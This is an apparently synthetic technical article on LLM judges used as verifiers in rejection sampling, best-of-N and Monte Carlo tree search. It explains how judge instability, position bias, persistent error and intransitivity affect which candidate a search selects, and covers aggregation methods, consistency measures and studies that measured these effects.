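# LLM judges as verifiers in rejection sampling and Monte Carlo tree search, and what their inconsistency does to selection

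## How search methods use a judge, and what an inconsistent judge is

A large language model writes by sampling, picking each next word at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently on every attempt. Developers use this by having the model attempt a hard problem many times and keeping the best attempt, which requires a way to recognise a good answer. A test suite can do that for a computer program. A long calculation or a prose argument often has no mechanical check, and many systems instead call a language model a second time to score or compare the answers.

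The generator is the model that writes the answers, called candidates, and the judge is the model that assesses them. Often one model does both. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or ranks candidates, such as a judge, a trained scoring model or a test suite.

Because a judge is a language model too, its verdicts can vary from call to call and contradict each other. It may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The amount of harm depends on how the search uses the verdicts.

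### One problem under three searches

Suppose a generator is asked how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and it can produce three answers. Candidate A starts from 999 numbers, subtracts the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5, adds back the 99 multiples of 10 that were subtracted twice, and gets 400, which is correct. Candidate B doesn't add anything back and gets 301. Candidate C is based on a misreading of the question, so it subtracts only the multiples of 10 and gets 900.

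Rejection sampling shows the judge one candidate at a time and stops when the judge accepts one. In the version that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests, the generator writes up to ten solutions, stopping when the verifier labels one correct. If the verifier accepts none, the last attempt becomes the answer. If the generator writes C first and the judge accepts it, the search returns 900 and the generator never writes A. *ETS* (2025), a paper on tree search, instead uses "rejection sampling" as a synonym for best-of-N.

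In best-of-N, the generator writes all N candidates before the judge chooses one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) defines the method as drawing N independent responses to a problem x, computing a reward r(x, y) for each response y, and returning the response with the highest reward. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of the N candidates is correct, and no selection rule can exceed it. A selection failure occurs when A is in the pool but the judge returns B or C.

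Selection here depends only on which candidate scores highest, so A may score 9 or 6 as long as B and C score less. Ties for the top score can therefore lower the quality of the selected candidate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality falls from 0.90 to about 0.74.

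Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can put the judge to work before any answer is complete. Coulom introduced it for computer Go, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe the single-player form that language-model systems use. For the counting problem the root of the tree is the question, and its branches might be "subtract the multiples" and "look at the last digit". The search then repeats four steps:

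- Selection walks down from the root, at each fork taking the branch with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus that is larger for branches with few visits.
- Expansion has the generator write possible next steps at the end of that path.
- Evaluation puts a value on the new step. Go programs did this by playing the game out to the end, whereas a language-model search may use a judge's score.
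- Backpropagation carries that value back up the path and updates the estimate at every node along it, which changes where the next round goes.

In some search trees, each node is a whole solution instead of a step. In MCTSr, one of the systems that Wei and colleagues survey, each new node is a rewrite of the solution above it, and the language model scores every solution several times between −100 and 100. A node's value is halfway between its average score and its lowest score, so a single low score pulls it down.

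Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that a ranking error in best-of-N spoils only the final choice, while in tree search it affects everything the generator writes afterwards. If the judge undervalues "look at the last digit" (the quick route, since the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9), the search explores other branches instead. The visit bonus in MCTS eventually brings the search back to a neglected branch, but a search that deletes low-scoring branches can't return to them.

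### Scores or comparisons

A judge can read candidates one at a time and give each an absolute score, read two together and pick the better one, or read three or more in one prompt. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls these pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging.

The usual argument for pairwise judging is that if the judge gives A an 8 in one call and C an 8 in another, the two 8s may not mean the same thing. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that absolute scores lack a common scale across calls and that judges tend to overrate plausible but wrong solutions. When the judge compares both candidates in one call, a drift in its standards between calls matters less. *From Weights to Words* (2026) also makes this point.

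Judges can distinguish candidates much better by comparing them directly than by scoring each one separately. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) found 86% accuracy for comparisons and 59% for absolute scores on 500 pairs of solutions to programming problems. They explain that the judge, when scoring solutions separately, recognised most correct ones but also passed many wrong ones. Landesberg, using GPT-5 as the judge on 7,000 pairs, found that separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and direct comparisons 3.9%.

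Pairwise judging does not always beat absolute scoring. When Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four candidates and counted the tokens spent, pairwise judging did worse, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o did better with comparisons (90.5% against 88.0% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences) but that smaller judges often did worse. On MT-Bench, another such set, the small judge Prometheus-2-7B reached 81.6% with absolute scores, at best 75.4% when it had to name the better answer, and 80.9% when it rated both answers in one call. Singh and colleagues saw gains from pairwise judging even with 4-billion-parameter models, possibly because their judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10 in the same prompt.

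A judge that compares candidates in separate pairs may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Absolute scores prevent such a cycle, because if A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

Pairwise comparisons also take more judge calls if the judge compares every pair. A round robin, which does this, needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N candidates. A knockout tournament needs only N − 1, because each comparison eliminates one candidate. For 16 candidates that is 120 comparisons against 15, and for 128 candidates 8,128 against 127. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and using a panel multiplies it by the number of judges. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs a knockout in which several verifiers vote on every match.

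Many designs fall between the two. Zhou and colleagues compare each of 20 candidates with four random peers per round, which makes 40 of the 190 possible comparisons. Singh and colleagues use one to three comparisons per candidate, and warn that a good candidate can be misranked because it met too few opponents.

### The kinds of inconsistency

Instability means that the judge gives different verdicts when asked the same question again. Shown A and B ten times in the same order, it might choose A seven times and B three. The verdicts vary because they are sampled, just as the generator's answers are. A developer can make the judge repeatable by always taking its most probable verdict, but this doesn't change the underlying probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that in 92 of 120 cases, averaging over the judge's whole probability distribution was more accurate than taking the most probable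 verdict.

Position bias is a tendency to favour a candidate for its place in the prompt. For example, a judge may pick whichever of A and C it sees first. Such a judge may still give the same verdict every time if the order stays fixed. The standard check, which Li and colleagues trace to work by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, is to ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. *From Weights to Words* discards such pairs instead. Zhou and colleagues put the candidates in random order. Each verdict is still biased, but across many verdicts the bias becomes noise that averaging can reduce.

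Persistent error is a wrong verdict that the judge gives on most repetitions. If it prefers B's 301 to A's 400 eight times in ten, taking the majority of several calls makes the wrong verdict more likely. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models this effect for a judge that accepts or rejects single candidates by giving each candidate its own probability q of acceptance on each call. A majority vote over five calls lowers the chance of accepting a wrong candidate from 20% to 5.8% when q = 0.2, but raises it from 80% to 94.2% when q = 0.8.

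Buvanesh and colleagues separate the two components as follows. Let p be the probability that the scoring procedure scores a given incorrect candidate at least as high as a given correct one. Then p = p² + p(1 − p), where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. At p = 0.5, both are 0.25. At p = 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is only 0.09. The variance is also 0.09 at p = 0.1, so a judge that is nearly always wrong about a pair is as consistent as one that is nearly always right. In their experiments, two models judged their own answers to maths, code and puzzle problems. More computation generally reduced the variance, while the bias levelled off. They extrapolate that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error. A judge whose errors were all persistent would pass every repetition test, so self-agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy.

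Intransitivity is a cycle in the judge's preferences. The judge might prefer answer A to B because B's subtraction is incomplete, B to C because C is based on a misreading of the question, and C to A because C is shorter and neater. Each verdict has some reason behind it, but the reasons differ from pair to pair, so the verdicts do not produce a ranking.

A cycle can also arise from instability alone. If the verdict on each of the three pairs were a coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles, so a quarter of all triples would look intransitive after one pass. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict for each pair shows whether the cycle is still there.

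A cycle among only incorrect candidates is harmless if the correct candidate beats them all. But a cycle that includes both correct and incorrect candidates must contain at least one verdict for an incorrect candidate over a correct one, because a cycle that leaves the correct candidates has to return to them. In the example, that verdict is C over A.

### Turning verdicts into a winner

After a round robin, a selection rule has to turn the verdicts into a choice. The Copeland winner is the candidate that wins the most comparisons. The Borda count gives each candidate a points total. In the version that Wei and colleagues describe for LLaMA-Berry, a tree-search system, a candidate gets +1 for each opponent it beats, −1 for each opponent that beats it and 0 for each draw.

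Copeland and Borda give the same order when each pair gets one verdict and there are no draws. They can give different orders when the judge repeats its comparisons, if Copeland uses the majority in each pair and Borda adds up all the votes. Suppose that in ten votes per pair, A beats both B and C by 6 to 4, while B beats C by 10 to 0. Copeland picks A because it wins both its pairings, but Borda picks B because it has 14 votes to A's 12.

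The Bradley-Terry model estimates a strength s for every candidate and predicts each comparison from the difference of two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a strength advantage of 1 raises that chance to about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends the model when there are too many pairs to compare them all. Zhou and colleagues prefer it to a raw win rate because a win over a strong opponent should count for more when each candidate meets only a few random opponents.

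The model cannot represent a cycle. Its odds multiply, so if A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. *From Weights to Words* treats this automatic transitivity as a convenience, but the fit achieves it by imposing an order on the verdicts, whether or not the judge had one.

Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The traditional procedure updates the ratings after each game, so the order of games can affect them, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once.

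### The three-candidate cycle

A perfectly stable judge can still have cyclic preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. In a knockout among these three candidates, two meet in an opening match and the winner faces the third, so there are three possible schedules.

| Sits out | Opening match | Final | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B | 400 (correct) |
| B | C beats A | B beats C | 301 (wrong) |
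| C | A beats B | C beats A | 900 (wrong) |

When three candidates form a cycle, each loses to only one other, and the candidate that sits out the first comparison always wins. The only opponent that could beat it loses that comparison, leaving it to face the one it can beat. The schedule therefore determines the winner. If the system draws the schedule at random, it selects the correct answer one time in three, the same rate as picking a candidate at random without any comparisons.

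Repeating the comparisons does not help, because this judge gives the same three verdicts each time. A round robin at least exposes the problem, since each candidate has one win and one loss and all three tie under both Copeland and Borda. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the candidates equal strength and predicts 50% for every pair. A judge that tosses a fair coin and splits its votes evenly produces the same fit, so the fitted strengths alone cannot distinguish the two judges.

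## How often judges contradict themselves: the AlpacaEval study and later measurements

The cyclic judge in the counting problem was hypothetical. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examined how often real judges behave this way on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models. A judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of one fixed baseline model. This design relies on transitivity, meaning that if model X beats the baseline more often than model Y does, X should also beat Y.

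Xu and colleagues took answers from 20 models and used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Both judges are old by 2026 (their GPT-4-Turbo dates from November 2023), so the study's percentages are a poor guide to current judges. For each pair of answers, they measured the probability that the judge would choose one over the other, twice in each order, and averaged the four results. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

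### Two measures of intransitivity

The percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT) is the share of instructions on which the judge's three verdicts about three models fit no ranking. This can happen when the verdicts form a cycle, or when A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C.

Xu and colleagues chose four triples of models based on the gaps in their AlpacaEval win rates. The table gives the PNT for each triple with the tie rule and without it, where any average above 50% counts as a win and any average below 50% counts as a loss.

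| Models, with AlpacaEval win rates | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart: GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Last two close: GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| First two close: Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
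| All close: Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent as a judge when the three models it compared were close in quality, with 68 non-transitive cases in 805 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's non-transitive rate stayed between about 21% and 23% regardless of the gaps between models.

PNT does not measure how strongly the judge preferred each answer. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of beating B, and B an 80% chance of beating C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should then have a 94% chance of beating C. If the judge gives A only a 55% chance, PNT does not count the inconsistency because the three preferences still don't form a cycle.

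The second measure, Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation (SNTD), does capture the shortfall. It predicts each pair's probability from the other two pairs and measures how far the prediction is from the observed probability, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. SNTD is the average of the three distances. For GPT-4-Turbo, it rose from 0.112 when the models were far apart to 0.143 when all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 throughout.

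### Comparison with a coin toss

When ties aren't allowed, the coin-tossing judge from the previous section produces a cycle in 25% of triples. Comparing GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21% to 23% with that figure makes the model look too close to random, because its measurement allowed ties. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes, of which 14 fit no ranking and only two are cycles. A judge that chose among win, loss and tie at random would therefore be inconsistent on 52% of triples.

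The figures without ties are the fairer comparison with 25%, and both judges fall far below it. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low figure is not evidence that it judges well. Xu and colleagues found that its verdicts mostly followed the order of the answers, so averaging over both orders left its preference close to 50% on many pairs. They suspect that other fixed biases, such as one toward longer answers, decided the small remaining margin. Such a bias can keep the figure low because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle.

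*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) derives the expected number of cycles for many kinds of random judge, including one that follows a fixed ranking with probability p on every pair, independently. Such a judge produces a cycle in a fraction p(1 − p) of triples, which is 25% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0.8 and 9% at p = 0.9. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate of 2.86% on the closest triple corresponds to p = 0.97, which would mean that it agrees with some ranking, not necessarily the correct one, 97% of the time. If a judge is wrong much more often than its cycle rate implies, many of its errors must follow a consistent but mistaken ranking.

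### What swapping the order removed

Position bias was common even in GPT-4-Turbo. On the closest triple, swapping the two answers changed which one it favoured in roughly 40% of comparisons. All three verdicts were unchanged after the swap on only 217 of the 805 instructions.

Position switching, which averages the results over both answer orders, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with putting the answers in a random order. The reduction was smallest for the three close models, which had the most non-transitive cases. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, position switching slightly increased the number of non-transitive cases because averages near 50% became ties.

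Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is only part of the explanation, and that a judge may also weigh different qualities in different pairs, which can produce cycles as in rock-paper-scissors. Some non-transitive cases did remain among verdicts that the swap left unchanged. But the closest triple had only one, compared with 67 among the 588 instructions where the swap changed a verdict, so the evidence for a stable rock-paper-scissors pattern is weak. The 67 cases don't prove that position bias causes cycles either, because a judge is more prone to both when the answers are nearly equal in quality.

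Changes to the prompt helped little. Adding a checklist of criteria reduced the non-transitive cases on the closest triple from 68 to 64. When GPT-4-Turbo had to write out its reasoning before deciding, its verdicts changed less often when the answers were swapped, but the non-transitive cases rose to 153. Even without the tie rule, these cases rose from 23 to 47. A prompt that reduces position bias can therefore increase intransitivity, at least in this judge.

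### Why the models did not form cycles

When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no three models formed a cycle. They attribute this to intransitive verdicts on single instructions being rare, so that the transitive majority outweighed them. When they used one randomly chosen call per comparison instead of averaging four, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. This test removed the order swap and the repeated calls together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

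Smaller violations remained after averaging. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Such differences made the ranking depend on the baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings.

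As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They tested the ranking against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. With a correction for answer length, the Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the number ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13.

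The length correction helped much more than the round robin. It had already raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with human votes from 81.4% to 95.0%, whereas the round robin added 4.0 points without the correction and 1.4 with it. The consistent bias towards long answers therefore reduced agreement with human votes more than the fixed baseline did.

Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, so Xu and colleagues also designed the Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) tournament. It first pairs a new model with a random opponent from the existing ranking. It then refits the Bradley-Terry strengths, pairs the new model with the unplayed opponent closest to it in strength, and repeats. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so joining a leaderboard of 20 takes five opponents instead of 19. SWIM's ranking matched Chatbot Arena's almost exactly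 as well as the full round robin's did.

Averages over many instructions can hide a few on which a judge is very inconsistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), judges compared texts for coherence, and the average rate of transitivity violations was below 5% for every judge. But between 33% and 50% of documents, depending on the judge, had at least one three-way cycle, and Mistral Small's violation rate reached 30.4% on one document. A search over answers to one problem depends on the judge's consistency on that problem, which can be much worse than its average.

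### The Kendall-Smith coefficient

A developer who has run a round robin can count the cycles in it from the number of wins alone. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one candidate beats both of the others. A candidate with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the number of cycles T:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, from 1940, compares T with the largest number of cycles possible among n candidates:

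ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T_max is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. ζ is 1 when a round robin has no cycles and 0 when it has as many as possible.

Suppose five candidates have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. In 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 of the 10 triples, one candidate beats the other two, so the remaining two triples are cycles. Since T_max is 5, ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. With 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 wins, there is one cycle and ζ = 0.8.

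When only the winner is needed, the position of the cycles matters more than their number. The winner is easier to choose in the round robin with the lower coefficient, because its top candidate beat all four others and both cycles are among those four. In the round robin with ζ = 0.8, the single cycle involves the top three candidates, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer any one of them.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested whether ζ can be used to detect unreliable rankings. They simulated verdicts on sets of 20, 50 and 100 items with a Bradley-Terry model, which makes items with similar scores harder to tell apart and provides a known true order. Rankings with a higher ζ were more accurate at every size. But rankings with the same ζ could differ in repeatability. At ζ = 0.5, the Kendall correlation between two independent runs was about 0.55 with 20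 items and 0.79 with 100.

The simulation is a favourable case for using ζ to predict accuracy, because its wrong verdicts are independent random errors. Those errors also cause the cycles, so cycles are a good measure of errors. But a judge that consistently reverses the whole order has ζ = 1. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

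They then had three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, decide which people should get priority for housing or emergency care. Llama had the highest ζ on all four datasets. Qwen produced the most repeatable rankings on all four, although its ζ was the lowest on three of them. Choosing the judge with the highest ζ would therefore have meant passing over the most repeatable one.

The share of triples that form cycles also stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew, whereas in the simulation it falls roughly with the square of the number of items, because most items in a large set are far apart. The link between ζ and accuracy comes from a model of error that these judges did not follow, so a high ζ on real verdicts is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

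### Asking the same question again

The usual way to suppress instability is to set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it samples, to 0. In principle, its verdicts should then never change.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on identical inputs and found that they still contradicted themselves. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison, counting a change to or from a tie as a flip. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 4.94% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, and 5.29% on AlpacaEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.13% on Arena-Hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest, 9.71% on AlpacaEval. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences in how cloud servers process requests together, but did not test this.

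The flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Half of this smaller group split three to seven or more evenly, and for those comparisons a single call gives close to a random verdict.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Ayyagari did not prevent the servers from returning stored replies, which could have lowered the flip rates, perhaps more for Haiku than for the others. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, and a larger one might have made it more or less stable. The reference answer always came first, so the rates don't include verdict changes caused by swapping the order of the answers.

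*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a smaller test with answers closer in quality and more random sampling. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that pair. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for 28% of the questions, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the majority. The order of the answers varied between trials, so the figures include position bias as well as instability.

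Ayyagari and Yagubyan use the term "flip rate" for different quantities. Yagubyan's is how often a judge gives its minority verdict, and Ayyagari's is how often two runs disagree. If a judge gives the minority verdict 20% of the time, Yagubyan's rate is 20% and Ayyagari's is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The 13.6% and the 4.94% therefore can't be compared directly.

Yagubyan also estimated how many trials a majority vote needs to give a stable verdict. On average, 11 trials were enough for the majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, and the least stable questions needed 15. Adding votes does not remove errors that the judge makes consistently.

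### From ranking models to choosing among samples

A search chooses among answers to one question, so it can't average over hundreds of instructions, which is what removed the cycles between models. Sixteen candidates also form 560 triples, so at GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate of 2.86%, a full round robin would contain about 16 cycles on average. The rate was that high even with four calls per comparison, two in each order.

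Ayyagari's comparisons were probably easier than those in a search. They matched answers from ten newer models against answers from early versions of GPT-4, and a judge is less likely to change its verdict when the difference in quality is clear. In the pilot for the same study, Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models from its own family, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, on 50 prompts. The judge's verdict changed at least once on 20% of them.

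The candidates in a search usually come from a single generator, so on average they don't differ in quality. Individual samples can still differ sharply, as 400 and 900 do in the counting problem, and a judge may find it easier to tell a right calculation from a wrong one than to choose between two acceptable essays. But many samples will be nearly equal, including wrong solutions that look as plausible as the right one. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the models were closest in quality, and position switching also helped least in those cases.

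## Rejection sampling and best-of-N with a judge's scores

In rejection sampling the judge only accepts or rejects each candidate, so the effect of its errors on the final answer is easy to calculate. The generator's success rate on a problem, p, is the chance that any one candidate is correct. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect candidates it accepts.

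### The acceptance formula

On each draw, the judge accepts a correct candidate with probability p × TPR and an incorrect one with probability (1 − p) × FPR. If it rejects the candidate, the next draw starts from the same odds. The accuracy of the returned answer is therefore the correct share of everything the judge accepts:

accuracy = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If p = 0.2, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, each draw has an 18% chance of producing a correct answer that the judge accepts and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts, so 18/26, or 69%, of accepted answers are correct. With no limit on draws, the search takes about 3.8 on average. A higher limit makes it more likely that the judge accepts something, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. If the developer allows ten draws and returns the last one when the judge rejects them all, the accuracy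 is 66%, three points lower than with no limit.

False acceptances do far more damage here than false rejections. Halving the FPR to 0.05 raises the accuracy to 82%, whereas raising the TPR to a perfect 1 raises it only to 71%. A false rejection mostly just means drawing another sample, but only if another draw is available. For example, in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, filtering with a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues solved on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was one attempt per issue.

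The same judge does much worse on harder problems. Accuracy falls from 97% at p = 0.8 to 16% at p = 0.02, because most of the candidates that reach the judge are then wrong. The formula therefore applies to one problem at a time, and using it with an average success rate can mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Using the measured solve rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

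### Repeating the verdict

If the judge's errors are independent from call to call, taking the majority of three verdicts raises TPR from 0.9 to 0.972 and lowers FPR from 0.1 to 0.028. Accuracy then rises from 69% to about 90%.

If the same error rates come from persistent errors, the majority vote always matches the first verdict and accuracy stays at 69%. A developer who records only one verdict per candidate can't tell which kind of judge they have.

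Collecting more verdicts per answer raises accuracy only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of incorrect ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tests this with answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts from eight language-model judges, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for incorrect ones. The share of problems solved changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

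The calls went to different models, but the models often made the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 incorrect answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Nine calls there cut the acceptance of incorrect answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions solved by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

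*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between language-model judges and decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On criteria with a graded scale, the decision models agreed with the language-model judges more than with the human labels. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language-model judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight.

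Extra verdicts also use up calls that could have produced more candidates. When a judge call counted as much against the budget as a candidate, always using nine judge calls did worse than always using one on both GPQA and MATH-500. Nine calls can still be the right choice on GPQA when the budget is large enough for many candidates too.

### Code that passes the tests but is wrong

A test suite normally gives the same verdict on the same program every time, so its errors are persistent. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much repeated sampling can help with this kind of verifier. They filtered programs with the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, then ran the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to see which of the passing programs were correct.

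For most models they used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They excluded tasks on which the original tests rejected a program that passed the larger suite, so the verifier had a true positive rate of 1 and only false acceptances could lower the accuracy.

Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, passing programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling against these tests could match one attempt by the stronger model. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

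*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a false positive rate on HumanEval of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, though it looks like the opposite, because the rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while they compared the share of passing programs that are wrong. If Vicuna solved 10% of attempts at a task and GPT-4o solved 85%, the acceptance formula would make 88% of Vicuna's passing programs correct and 95% of GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o would write far fewer wrong programs.

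Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and finding no passing program earned 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. Under this scoring, an answer is worth returning only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct, so the search above, whose answers were correct 69% of the time, would lose 0.54 points per answer on average.

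A higher limit on attempts hurts because the extra attempts go mostly to hard tasks. Easy tasks usually produce a correct program within a few attempts, while on hard ones a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. Wrong answers rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

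These experiments used human-written tests, so their numbers don't apply to language-model judges. Such judges still face a ceiling, because it requires only that the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers and that repetition doesn't remove those errors.

### How the threshold changes the result

If a judge gives scores, the developer can choose how strict it is by setting a threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and the TPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, from the bottom left, where the judge accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

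Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given problem, p and this curve determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N. Two invented judges show how this works. Both give every answer a score of 10, 7 or 0. Each gives a 10 to half of the correct answers and a 7 to another 40%. The strict judge gives a 10 to 2% of the incorrect answers and a 7 to 8%, and the lenient judge gives each of those scores to 5%. With p = 0.2 and random tie-breaking, the results are:

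| Method | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a score of 7 or 10 | 69% (3.8 draws on average) | 69% (3.8 draws) |
| Accept only a 10 | 86% (8.6 draws) | 71% (7.1 draws) |
| Best of 2 | 33% | 33% |
| Best of 4 | 52% | 50% |
| Best of 16 | 82% | 70% |
| Best of 64 | 86% | 71% |

With few candidates the judges look equally good. With many, the pool almost always contains a 10, so the accuracy depends on how many of the answers with a 10 are correct. On the ROC curve this corresponds to the slope at the bottom left, which is 25 for the strict judge (0.5/0.02) and 10 for the lenient one (0.5/0.05). If that slope is m, both methods approach the same limit:

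limit = m·p / (m·p + 1 − p)

Best-of-N takes the whole curve into account before it reaches this limit. If T(F) is the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is F, its accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

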